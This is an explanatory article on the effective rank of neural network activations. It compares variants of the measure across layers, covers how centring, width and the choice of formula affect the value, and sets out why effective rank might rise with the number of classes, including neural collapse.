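# Effective rank of hidden representations across layers, and its dependence on the number of classes

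## What does the effective rank of a layer measure?

Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of data points spreads over. Researchers compute it from a neural network's hidden representations, usually one layer at a time, to find where the network squeezes them into a few directions and where it spreads them out. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the measure in signal processing as an extension of the rank of a matrix. Effective rank can take values between whole numbers, whereas rank is always a whole number and so cannot be lowered gradually by an optimization method that works in small steps.

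### Activations as a cloud of points

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, or its hidden representation of that input, and each position in the list is a unit. A layer with D units represents each input as a point in D-dimensional space. D is often several hundred, or several thousand in large language models.

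To measure a layer, a researcher runs n inputs through the network and stacks the layer's activations for each input into a table with n rows and D columns, called the activation matrix. Models of text or video produce a separate list of activations for every token (such as a fragment of a word or a patch of video), so the researcher must also decide how to turn these lists into rows. To get one row per input, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, keep the activations at a single token position in each text, while Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERSCOPE*, average over the tokens of each video.

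The next step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Without this step, the calculation counts the cloud's distance from the origin as spread. For example, a cloud might have variance 1 in each of three directions, with its centre 10 units from the origin along one of them. Its effective rank is 3 after centring, because the three directions have equal variance. Without centring, the offset adds 100 to one of the three values and the effective rank comes out at about 1.1, although the scatter of the points is the same.

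### Variance shares and ordinary rank

The centred cloud can be pictured as an ellipsoid. Its longest axis is the direction along which the points vary most. The next axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to that one, and so on until the directions run out. These axes are the principal directions. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds them and attaches to each a singular value σᵢ, which is proportional to the length of the axis. Squaring a singular value and dividing by n − 1 gives the variance of the points along that direction. Only the proportions matter for effective rank, so the division cancels out:

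pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The pᵢ are the variance shares. They add up to 1, and the full list of them is the layer's spectrum.

The ordinary rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. A cloud that lies exactly in a plane has rank 2, however many units the layer has. Real activations almost never lie exactly in a plane, because small irregularities in the inputs, and even rounding error, spread the cloud slightly in every direction. Each direction adds 1 to the rank, however small the spread. Nearly every layer therefore has the highest rank its matrix allows, so rank is useless for comparing layers. A researcher can treat singular values below some threshold as zero, but the result then depends on the threshold chosen.

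Roy and Vetterli illustrate the problem with two strongly correlated random variables. Their covariance matrix has rank two, but almost all the variation is along one line, so the effective rank is slightly above one. With a correlation of 0.99, for instance, the variance shares are 0.995 and 0.005, and the effective rank is 1.03.

### The formula

Effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the spectrum:

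effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Entropy is high when the shares of variance are even and low when a few dominate. If k directions each hold 1/k of the variance, the entropy is ln k, and its exponential is k. For an uneven spectrum, the result is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) points out that ecologists have long used the same calculation to count the "effective number of species" in a community.

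Suppose a layer's activations vary along three directions, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The largest share contributes 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.347, to the entropy. Each smaller share contributes 0.25 × ln 4, which is also 0.347. The entropy is therefore 1.04, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 2.83. This is a little under three because the layer doesn't use the three directions equally. The table compares this spectrum with some others.

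| Spectrum | Ordinary rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| All variance in one direction | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | 2.83 |
| The same three directions with 99% of the variance; 1% spread evenly over 100 more | 103 | 3.10 |
| The same three directions with 80% of the variance; 20% spread evenly over 100 more | 103 | 9.52 |

Adding faint noise raises the ordinary rank from 3 to 103 but barely changes the effective rank. With the heavier noise in the last row, the effective rank more than triples, even though the three main directions still hold four fifths of the variance. Del Giudice stresses that the measure does not distinguish signal from noise, so adding noise to a set of correlated variables raises it. A high value can mean that a layer represents many distinct things, or that it has a long tail of unimportant variation.

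Effective rank also does not determine the shape of the distribution. One ellipsoid in the same tutorial has an effective dimensionality of exactly 2, yet it is a solid body stretched along one axis, not a flat disc. Likewise, an effective rank of 10 does not mean that the activations vary along only ten directions.

Roy and Vetterli give the effective rank a more concrete meaning, using a theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. They take R independent random vectors, each with M components and all with the same spectrum, and multiply their components together in every combination. Writing out the result exactly takes M^R coefficients. As R grows, a much smaller number, roughly the effective rank raised to the power R, is enough to make the relative error vanish. So the effective rank is, on average, the number of coefficients per vector that matter.

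The effective rank has a minimum of 1, when all the variance lies along a single direction. It is undefined if every input produces identical activations, because there is then no variance. Its maximum is the smaller of n − 1 and D, reached when the variance is spread equally across that many directions. *IConE* (2026), a paper on preventing collapse in self-supervised learning, gives the upper limit as min(N, d), which applies before centring. Centring changes n to n − 1 because the rows of a centred matrix add up to zero, so the last row follows from the others.

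A table with 150 rows cannot give an effective rank above 149, even in a layer with 512 units. Small samples also bias the estimate downward when it is well below this limit. Del Giudice explains that they exaggerate the large variances and shrink the small ones, and that the bias can be severe when there are about as many variables as observations. A difference in effective rank between two datasets can therefore be partly due to their sizes.

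Multiplying all activations by the same constant or rotating the whole cloud of activations leaves effective rank unchanged, but stretching a single unit changes it. The 2007 definition and RankMe, a popular version in machine learning, use shares of the singular values instead of shares of variance, which gives a higher number when the spectrum is uneven.

### The depth profile and its uses

A depth profile plots a measurement against layer number. To make one, researchers run the same inputs through the network and compute the effective rank at each layer. A fall in effective rank means the variation has become concentrated in fewer directions, which researchers call compression.

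Effective rank profiles differ considerably between kinds of model. In language models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) shows entropy falling into the middle layers and rising again towards the output. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) finds nearly the reverse in tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models that take a table with some labelled rows and predict the missing labels. In these models, the number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance rises sharply in the early layers, stays high through the middle and falls near the output. The two papers use different measures, models and inputs, any of which could explain the contrast.

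The profile can also change during training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe in small transformers across eight tasks and four model sizes. In all 32 combinations, the layers nearest the output collapsed most. In the smallest model on one task, RankMe was 8.2 at the first layer and 1.7 at the last. Once the model had acquired the skill, the middle layers spread out again while the final layer stayed compressed.

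Collapse is also why effective rank is so common in self-supervised learning, where networks learn without labels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network learns to predict its own representation of one view of an input from another view, typically one with parts masked out. It could predict perfectly by giving every input the same representation, but that representation would be useless. Partial collapse leaves the representations varying along only a few directions, which ordinary rank can miss. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) therefore used effective rank to track collapse across more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) computes effective rank every ten training steps and treats a drop as a sign that dimensions are being lost.

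Deciding when an effective rank is too low is harder. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models*, found an effective rank of 65.32 for a pretrained molecule encoder on a set of drug-like molecules and took it as evidence of collapse. The same value might be unremarkable in a language model's middle layers. A low value also doesn't show what caused it. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that a layer can have a collapsed spectrum even when its inputs and the weights before it have full rank. This happens if the layer's weights pick out directions that the previous layer's weights barely produce.

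The remaining use is choosing which layer's activations to use. People often train a small model on activations from inside a pretrained network, and the last layer is not always the best source. The direct way to compare layers is to freeze the network, train a separate linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations, and test it on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that flat boundaries are enough to separate the classes at that layer. Interpreting the accuracy requires a baseline, such as the share of examples in the most common class, or the accuracy of the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

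*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio in 2016, who saw classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. This pattern doesn't hold in every model. When Yan and colleagues probed nine layers of another molecule encoder for ten chemical groups, the first layer gave the best accuracy for all ten.

Probing requires labels and a new probe for every layer and task. Effective rank requires neither, so it would be a convenient substitute if it identified the same layers. The evidence that it does is mixed. Among the measures Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested on seven video and multimodal models, RankMe was the strongest for classification and clustering, but they concluded that it is not a universal layer selector. Wang and colleagues looked for the layers of language models that best reveal a false answer. Choosing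 the layer with the highest RankMe was unreliable, as were the other existing criteria they tested, and the position of the best layer varied substantially with both the dataset and the model.

### The model and the task

Every row of an activation matrix comes from an input, so a layer's effective rank depends on the data used to measure it, even when a paper presents it as a fact about the network. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, divided effective rank by layer width to compare models of different sizes, and found that this ratio was lower in larger models. They measured it on one dataset, Winogrande, which consists of short sentence puzzles. The trend may well hold for other texts, but their activation matrices would be different.

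Classification tasks differ in their class count, C, the number of distinct labels the model has to choose between. A medical table might have two (ill or healthy) and a table of handwritten digits ten. To see whether effective rank varies with C, a researcher can compute both for many datasets and take their Pearson correlation, r. The correlation is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. It does not measure how steep the line is, and it cannot establish that one quantity causes the other.

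In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 49 datasets. They judged "constant low rank" too strong a description because of the correlation they found at one model's final layer. That model had the same weights for every dataset, and only the tables changed, so a low effective rank may depend on the task as well as the model.

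## How much does the answer depend on the formula?

Two researchers can compute the effective rank of the same layer, cite the same paper for the formula, and get answers that differ by a factor of seven. The paper is Roy and Vetterli's, which takes shares of the singular values themselves:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

Many later papers square the singular values first, which turns the pᵢ into shares of variance. Del Giudice credits Roy and Vetterli with an estimator built on variances. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compute both versions, calling the unsquared one RankMe and citing Roy and Vetterli for the squared one. Yan and colleagues also squared the singular values to get their value of 65.32 for a molecule encoder.

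### Singular values or their squares

Both readings are defensible, because the 2007 definition applies to any matrix. Applying it to the activation matrix gives shares of singular values, while applying it to the covariance matrix of the activations gives shares of variance, because its singular values are the variances along the principal directions.

Roy and Vetterli illustrate effective rank with covariance-like matrices. One describes four variables arranged in a ring, with a correlation of ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposite variables. At ρ = 0.5, the singular values' shares of their sum are 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625, and the effective rank is 3.08. The same definition applied to a table of data with those correlations gives 3.72.

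The theory in Roy and Vetterli's 2007 paper supports using squared singular values for activations. When they apply Campbell's theorem, they normalise the variances of a random vector to sum to one, and the variances of a set of activations are proportional to σ², not σ.

Plain singular values give more weight to directions with little variance. This can be an advantage, because a linear classifier can scale up such a direction and may use it to separate classes. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) connects RankMe to a related idea, Cover's theorem, which implies that more useful directions can make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary. Neither version of effective rank uses labels, so neither can show whether a direction is useful.

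*Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) writes RankMe as the entropy, without the final exponential, so a layer that would otherwise score 12.4 scores 2.5. Omitting the exponential doesn't change the order of the layers, but it can change a Pearson correlation with another quantity, such as class count. *IConE* defines both effective rank and RankMe with plain singular values, and the definitions differ only in that effective rank includes centring. However, the paper standardises all its embeddings before computing either measure, which already centres them. By these definitions the two measures should be identical, so their agreement is not additional evidence against collapse.

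### Other ways of counting directions

Several other measures start from the same spectrum:

- The **numerical rank** is the number of singular values above a chosen threshold.
- The **participation ratio** is one divided by the sum of the squared variance shares, 1 / Σ pᵢ². Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calls it "effective dimension".
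- The **stable rank** is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction, or 1 / p₁, for centred data. Arputharaj and colleagues point out that it then equals NE Sum, a measure that He and Ozay proposed in 2022.

Del Giudice shows that effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all come from one formula, the Rényi entropy. Its exponential is

N = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

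The order q controls how much the large shares dominate. At q = 0, every nonzero share counts as 1, and N is the ordinary rank. As q approaches 1, N approaches the effective rank. At q = 2, N is the participation ratio. As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and N approaches the stable rank. Because N never increases with q, the ordinary rank is the highest of the four for any spectrum and the stable rank is the lowest. All four are equal only if the nonzero shares are equal.

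Suppose one direction holds 60% of a layer's variance, and 100 other directions hold 0.4% each. The table gives each measure for this spectrum. Its last column shows the effect of skipping centring when the mean activation is far from the origin.

| Measure | Centred | Not centred, distant mean |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank (threshold: one thousandth of the largest variance) | 101 | 1 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 85 | 41 |
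| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 76 | 1 |
| Effective rank from variance shares | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable rank | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The centred values range from 1.7 to 101 because the measures weight the 100 faint directions very differently. In the sum of squares behind the participation ratio, the large direction contributes 0.36 and the faint ones together contribute 0.0016. In the entropy behind the effective rank, the large direction contributes 0.31 and the faint ones 2.21. Using singular values instead of variances gives the faint directions even more weight. The large direction has 150 times the variance of each faint one but only 12 times the singular value, so the faint directions' combined share rises from 40% to 89%.

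Numerical rank is the most fragile measure. Raising the threshold from one thousandth to one hundredth of the largest variance lowers it from 101 to 1. Stable rank is too insensitive, because it ignores how the remaining variance is spread beyond the first direction. It is 2 for both a spectrum of 0.5 and 0.5 and one of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Del Giudice advises against stable rank for this reason, and recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio for a more conservative count.

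Gaps of this size occur in real models. In the last layer of the tabular model that Biloš and colleagues studied, the mean effective rank was 25.2 and the mean participation ratio was 3.25. Yadav trained 11 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and found final participation ratios between 1.9 and 4.2. These ratios would look like near-total collapse if compared with a typical RankMe score.

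The measures can also disagree about which of two layers has the higher dimensionality. Suppose the layer in the table feeds into one with five directions that each hold 20% of the variance, for which every measure gives 5. The effective rank falls from 12.4 to 5, which looks like compression, while the participation ratio rises from 2.8 to 5, which looks like expansion. Both calculations are correct, because the second layer lacks the first layer's many low-variance directions and spreads its variance more evenly.

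### Centring, scaling and the choice of matrix

In the last column of the table, the mean activation is offset from the origin along the direction of largest variance, by three times the typical distance of the points from their own centre. Without centring, this offset adds 9 to that direction's variance of 0.6. The squared version falls the most proportionally, from 12.4 to 1.4. The version with plain singular values falls from 85 to 41, and RankMe would give 41 because its standard calculation does not centre the data. Adding the same vector to every activation does not change the distances between activations, but in this example it roughly halves RankMe.

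An offset can also raise the count. If the points lie on a line that doesn't pass through the origin, the uncentred matrix spans two directions, while the centred matrix spans only one.

Some researchers also standardise the data, dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation so that every unit has the same variance. If the 101 directions in the example were separate units, 91 directions would then be needed for 90% of the variance, and every other measure in the table would give 101. Del Giudice regards standardising as perhaps the only reasonable option when the columns have arbitrary or incompatible scales, such as age and income. Otherwise, the researcher has to decide whether the largest variances should dominate. For a network's units there's no obvious answer, since a later layer can rescale them but may also respond to the differences in size.

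Choices like these can change which layer a researcher picks. In each of 21 comparisons on video models, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues picked the layer with the highest effective rank and measured how far its performance fell short of the best layer's. The average shortfall was 1.43 percentage points with RankMe and 3.99 with the squared, centred and standardised version. Always choosing the last layer gave an average shortfall of 2.49 points, which was worse than RankMe but better than the other version. The two versions differ in three ways, so these results don't establish which difference matters.

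The matrix can differ too. *RankUp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2007 formula to an advertising recommender, but the rows of its matrix are the tokens of a single input. It computes an effective rank for each input and averages the results, which measures how varied the tokens within an input are. A model that produced the same varied set of tokens for every user would score well, even though its representations did not distinguish one user from another. RankMe has also been computed on different layers. Its inventors used the output of a projector, a small network that self-supervised training adds and then discards. Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the layer before the projector, because public models usually come without one.

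### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is a different kind of quantity. It is the number of independent directions in which a point could move while staying on the surface that its neighbours form, and that surface may be curved. A popular estimator, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, needs only each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Call the ratio of the second distance to the first μ. In d dimensions, the volume around a point grows as the d-th power of the radius, so when d is large the second neighbour is rarely much farther away than the first. The probability that μ exceeds a value x is x^(−d). Half of all points therefore have a ratio above 2 in one dimension, above 1.41 in two, and above 1.07 in ten. For N points, the estimate is

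d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, because they vary equally in two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on the circle can move only along it. A curve that varies equally in 100 directions has an effective rank of 100 and still an intrinsic dimension of 1. Effective rank can also be lower than intrinsic dimension. A solid cloud with the spectrum in the table has an effective rank of only 12.4 but an intrinsic dimension of 101, because a point in it can move even in the directions with the least variance.

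An estimate from real data would be well below 101. Arputharaj and colleagues note that the two-neighbour method moderately underestimates the dimension when the true value exceeds 20. Their estimates typically varied by 7.6% from one batch of images to another. Noise blurs the smallest distances first, so noise about as large as the gaps between neighbours raises the estimate even if it adds almost nothing to the variance.

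Intrinsic dimension and effective rank can change in opposite directions across layers. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from each point's 100 nearest neighbours. In the video model V-JEPA 2, this estimate peaked in the middle layers and then dropped sharply, while effective rank, measured by RankMe, rose near the end. Whether the last layers appear to compress or expand the data therefore depends on the measure.

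### Spectral decay and width

Arputharaj and colleagues tested several spectral measures on artificial spectra, so that no model or dataset could affect the result. They made the variance along the i-th direction proportional to i^(−α) and scaled the total to 1. The spectrum is flat when α = 0. When α is positive, it drops steeply at first and then levels off. When α is negative, the spectrum has a long plateau followed by a sharp drop, once sorted from largest to smallest. They varied α from −2 to 2 and the width (the number of units) from 100 to 5,000. The negative values matter because the spectra of real image models with about 1,000 units had this plateau shape.

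RankMe and NE Sum both peaked at α = 0 and fell faster on the positive side than on the negative. Near the peak, NE Sum changed steeply, while RankMe hardly changed. At a width of 1,000, for example, raising α from 0 to 0.2 lowers NE Sum from 1,000 to 313, while RankMe stays above 990. NE Sum is sensitive here because it depends on the largest share, which grows quickly once the spectrum is no longer flat. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, was uninformative near the peak and most sensitive for extreme spectra.

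Both RankMe and NE Sum also rise with width, so a wide model can score higher than a narrow one just because it has more units. The usual correction is to divide by width. Arputharaj and colleagues found that this works when α is zero or negative, because the measures then grow in proportion to width. When α is positive, they grow more slowly, so the ratio falls as the layer gets wider, even though the variance follows the same decay rule. The next table shows the values at α = 1, with the ratio to width in brackets.

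| Width | RankMe | Effective rank from variance shares | NE Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 (0.84) | 40 (0.40) | 5.2 (0.052) |
| 1,000 | 787 (0.79) | 180 (0.18) | 7.5 (0.0075) |
| 5,000 | 3,820 (0.76) | 487 (0.10) | 9.1 (0.0018) |

Dividing effective rank by the number of units also fails when the extra units don't change the spectrum. If a layer of 200 units and a layer of 2,000 units both have the spectrum with 101 directions, their effective ranks are the same, but the ratio is ten times lower for the wider layer.

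This complicates the finding of Szatkowski and colleagues that effective rank divided by width is lower in larger language models. They interpret the decline as a sign of greater redundancy, which may be right, but part of it could come from dividing by width. That part would probably be small with plain singular values, since the ratio in the table falls only from 0.84 to 0.76 over a fiftyfold increase in width. It could be larger with variance shares, where the ratio falls by a factor of four. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues avoid the problem by using undivided values in their analysis and dividing only in their plots. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, dividing RankMe by width reversed its rank correlation with accuracy across Arputharaj and colleagues' models, from 0.42 to −0.55.

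### Which disagreements are about the formula?

Some papers use different names for the same measure. Yadav's effective dimension is the participation ratio, and NE Sum is the stable rank of centred data. Taking the exponential of an entropy gives an effective rank. There is no similar conversion from RankMe to an effective rank based on variance, because the difference between them depends on the whole spectrum.

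Some comparisons between formulas are still possible if both papers centre and scale their data in the same way. The effective rank from singular values is never lower than the one from variance shares, which is never lower than the participation ratio. So if one layer's participation ratio is higher than another layer's effective rank from singular values, the first layer is higher on all three measures. If one layer's effective rank from singular values is higher than another layer's participation ratio, we can't tell which layer is higher on any one measure, because even two identical layers could give 85 for the first and 3 for the second.

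The difference in formulas may explain why language models and tabular models seem to have opposite depth profiles. One study measured entropy and the other counted the directions needed for 90% of the variance, and one of these measures can rise while the other falls. For example, the spectrum with 101 directions has an effective rank of 12.4 and needs 76 directions to reach 90%, whereas a spectrum of 20 equal directions has a higher effective rank, 20, but needs only 18. We can't tell whether the two kinds of model really differ until someone computes the same measure on both.

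The relationship with class count may also depend on the formula. Biloš and colleagues found that class count correlates with effective rank, which is sensitive to low-variance directions. If extra classes mainly add such directions, effective rank could rise clearly with class count while the participation ratio barely changes.

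## Why might effective rank rise with the number of classes?

A classifier has to give inputs from different classes different activations. Two classes can differ along a single direction, while the means of ten classes can span up to nine independent directions. If a network uses all the available directions, its effective rank should rise with the number of classes. The visibility of this rise depends on how much of the layer's variance is related to the classes.

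### Between-class and within-class variance

Suppose a layer has one unit and we pass it four inputs. The two inputs from class A have activations of 1 and 3, and the two from class B have activations of 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The total variance, which is the average squared distance of the activations from the overall mean, is 10. The between-class variance, which is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, accounts for 9 of this. The remaining 1 is within-class variance, which is the average squared distance of the activations from their own class mean.

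The same split works in a layer with many units. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write it with covariance matrices, which record the variance along every direction at once:

Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between is the covariance of the class means, and Σ_within is the average covariance within the classes. Both weight each class in proportion to its number of inputs.

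Σ_between has rank at most C − 1, because the centred class means, weighted by class size, add up to zero. For example, the centred means of two classes lie on a line through the origin, and those of three classes lie in a plane.

This limit applies only to the class means. With n inputs, within-class variance can occupy up to n − C directions if the layer has enough units. On datasets with two or three classes, Biloš and colleagues found a mean effective rank of 21.1 in the last layer of TabPFNv2, a tabular model. The class means can supply at most two directions on these datasets, so most of the effective rank must come from variation within classes.

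### Neural collapse

The within-class part almost disappears in one well-studied situation. Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers of three common designs on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. In the last layer before the classifier, the activations of each class converged on their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues called this pattern neural collapse.

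Equally spaced class means form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

A simplex is symmetric, so its variance is the same in all C − 1 directions. With no within-class variance left, the spectrum consists of C − 1 equal shares, and the effective rank is exactly C − 1. The participation ratio and the stable rank are also C − 1. A fully collapsed layer would have an effective rank of 1 for two classes, 9 for ten and 99 for a hundred.

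This holds only under certain conditions. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) assumes balanced classes and a layer with at least C − 1 units. A layer with 512 units, for example, cannot hold a simplex of 1,000 classes. A training loss near zero also does not guarantee collapse. Where training penalises only the classifier's weights, it can shrink those weights and enlarge the activations by the same factor. This lowers the penalty without changing the predictions, so the loss can approach zero without collapse.

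Class imbalance lowers the effective rank even if the class means are equally spaced. *Overtaught, Underlearned* (2026) considers groups of identical vectors, with each group at right angles to the others. Without centring, the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the group sizes. Ten equal groups give 10, but if one group holds 91% of the vectors and the other nine hold 1% each, the effective rank is 1.6. Centring weakens the effect, giving 5.3 for the unequal groups and 9 for the equal ones. A dataset with ten classes, most of them rare, can therefore have an effective rank similar to that of a dataset with far fewer classes.

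Effective rank also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not occur on test images for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. Representations of new inputs keep some within-class variance, so their effective rank need not be close to C − 1.

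### When only part of the variance is between classes

Most layers are somewhere between no class structure and full collapse. Suppose a share b of the variance is between classes and lies evenly in C − 1 directions. The rest is within classes and lies evenly in m other directions, at right angles to the first set. Each class direction then has a variance share of b/(C − 1), and each of the others has (1 − b)/m. The entropy of this spectrum is

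H(b) + b ln(C − 1) + (1 − b) ln m

where H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) is the entropy of the split itself. Taking the exponential gives

effective rank = exp(H(b)) × (C − 1)^b × m^(1−b)

The formula depends on the number of classes, C, only through (C − 1)^b. Effective rank grows almost in proportion to C − 1 when b is close to 1, and barely grows when b is close to 0. The table gives the results for m = 30.

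| Between-class share b | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 109.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 121.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

At b = 0.9, going from two classes to ten raises the effective rank from 1.9 to 14.1. At b = 0.1, the same change raises it only from 29.6 to 36.8, even though the class means go from lying on a line to forming a nine-dimensional simplex. When b is low, effective rank alone could therefore hide a large change in the layer's geometry. The classes can still be easy to tell apart at low b. In this example, the within-class variation lies entirely outside the directions that separate the class means, so a linear classifier could ignore it and separate the classes perfectly.

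The table also shows that the effective rank can be well above C − 1 even when class structure is strong. With ten classes and b = 0.9, the within-class directions hold only a tenth of the variance, but they raise the effective rank from 9 to 14.1.

If b stays constant, the first few extra classes have the largest effect. Going from two classes to three doubles C − 1, while going from nine to ten raises it by an eighth. A plot of effective rank against class count would then curve, so a Pearson correlation would describe the relationship imperfectly.

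But b may not stay constant. Suppose a layer has b = 0.1 on a two-class task and b = 0.9 on a ten-class task, perhaps because the ten classes are much easier to tell apart. The layer's effective rank then falls from 29.6 to 14.1, even though the class means occupy eight more directions.

Depth is one reason for b to vary. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, each layer shrinks a measure of within-class variation by a roughly constant factor. The proof covers linear networks whose inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. In the paper's experiments, ordinary nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern.

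If each layer divides the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by nine, the between-class share of the variance, b, could be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in three successive layers. Going from two classes to ten would then multiply the effective rank by 1.2 in the first layer, 3 in the second and 7.2 in the third. So a correlation between effective rank and class count might be visible only near the output, even if the class means formed a perfect simplex in every layer.

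The formula extends to real spectra, which are not made of two flat blocks, by replacing C − 1 and m with the effective ranks of Σ_between and Σ_within. The result is exact if the two parts occupy separate directions. If they overlap, the true effective rank is lower than the formula gives, by a factor of at most exp(H(b)), which never exceeds 2.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on how similar language models' outputs are, notes that the pooled effective rank of groups of outputs can exceed the between-group effective rank plus the average effective rank of the individual groups. It attributes this to within-group and between-group variation lying in different subspaces. That alone is not enough, because the effective rank of a sum of two covariance matrices is never more than the sum of their effective ranks. The groups must also vary in different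 directions from one another. For example, if each of ten classes varies along its own line, every class has an effective rank of 1, but Σ_within can have an effective rank of 10.

### Separable classes can share directions

The argument so far has assumed that class means spread out as much as they can, but the rank of Σ_between can be lower than C − 1. Suppose ten classes have their means at the points 1 to 10 along a line, with little variation around each. A linear classifier can separate all ten by giving class c the score cx − c²/2, where x is the position along the line, because the class with the highest score is always the one whose mean is nearest to x. Yet Σ_between has a rank of 1, as it would with two classes. At b = 0.9 and m = 30, the effective rank is 1.9, compared with 14.1 when the means spread out fully.

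In ordinal regression, where the labels have an order (such as one to five stars), the class means converge on a single line in order of rank, according to a proof cited in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026). Similarly, *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found that in networks trained to predict numbers, the last layer's activations collapsed onto as many directions as there were numbers to predict. A network that predicts a star rating as one number would therefore end up with one direction, whereas a classifier with five unordered labels could use four.

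Effective rank can also rise with no change in the number of classes. In the two-class example with b = 0.1, increasing the number of within-class directions from 30 to 38 raises the effective rank from 29.6 to 36.6. Adding eight classes instead raises it to 36.8. The two changes are therefore nearly indistinguishable by effective rank alone.

Conversely, the number of classes can change while the effective rank stays the same. For example, in a collapsed classifier of handwritten digits, the ten class means form a simplex with an effective rank of 9. If we relabel the same activations as odd or even, the number of classes falls from ten to two, and the between-class share of the variance drops from 1 to 0.11, because most of the differences between digits now count as within-class variation. The effective rank is still 9, since its calculation doesn't use the labels.

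### The low-rank objection

Theoretical work since 2024 has shown that even ordinary deep classifiers can have a reason to use fewer than C − 1 directions.

Much of the theory of neural collapse rests on the unconstrained features model. This model assumes that the earlier layers of a network can produce any activations, so it optimises the activations entering the last part of the network directly, together with the remaining weights. When only one layer of weights follows these activations, neural collapse is the optimal solution. Researchers expected it to be optimal in deeper versions of the model too, partly because experiments had found collapse in several of the last layers, a pattern known as deep neural collapse.

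Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, proved that deep neural collapse is not always optimal for networks trained with squared error and weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. For networks with at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, they constructed a solution with a lower loss. Their networks have no bias terms, so under full collapse the means of the C classes are at right angles to each other. The baseline rank is therefore C before centring and C − 1 after it.

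For ten classes, their solution uses five directions and assigns each class a different pair, since five directions form exactly ten pairs. In the intermediate layers, each class mean is the sum of the two directions in its pair. After centring, the means spread evenly over four directions instead of nine. With r directions there are r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 directions are enough for 105 classes. The rank therefore rises roughly as the square root of the number of classes. A final nonlinear step brings the class means back to full rank so that the output can match the labels.

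Weight decay on a stack of layers favors matrices that use fewer directions. In a simplified model without most of the nonlinear steps, the smallest penalty needed to produce a matrix through L layers is proportional to the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With ten layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 40% as much to the penalty as a singular value of 1. As layers are added, the size of each singular value matters less, and the penalty comes close to a count of the directions used. Within-class variation needlessly raises the penalty for the same reason, and Súkeník and colleagues proved that its collapse in the last layer remains optimal.

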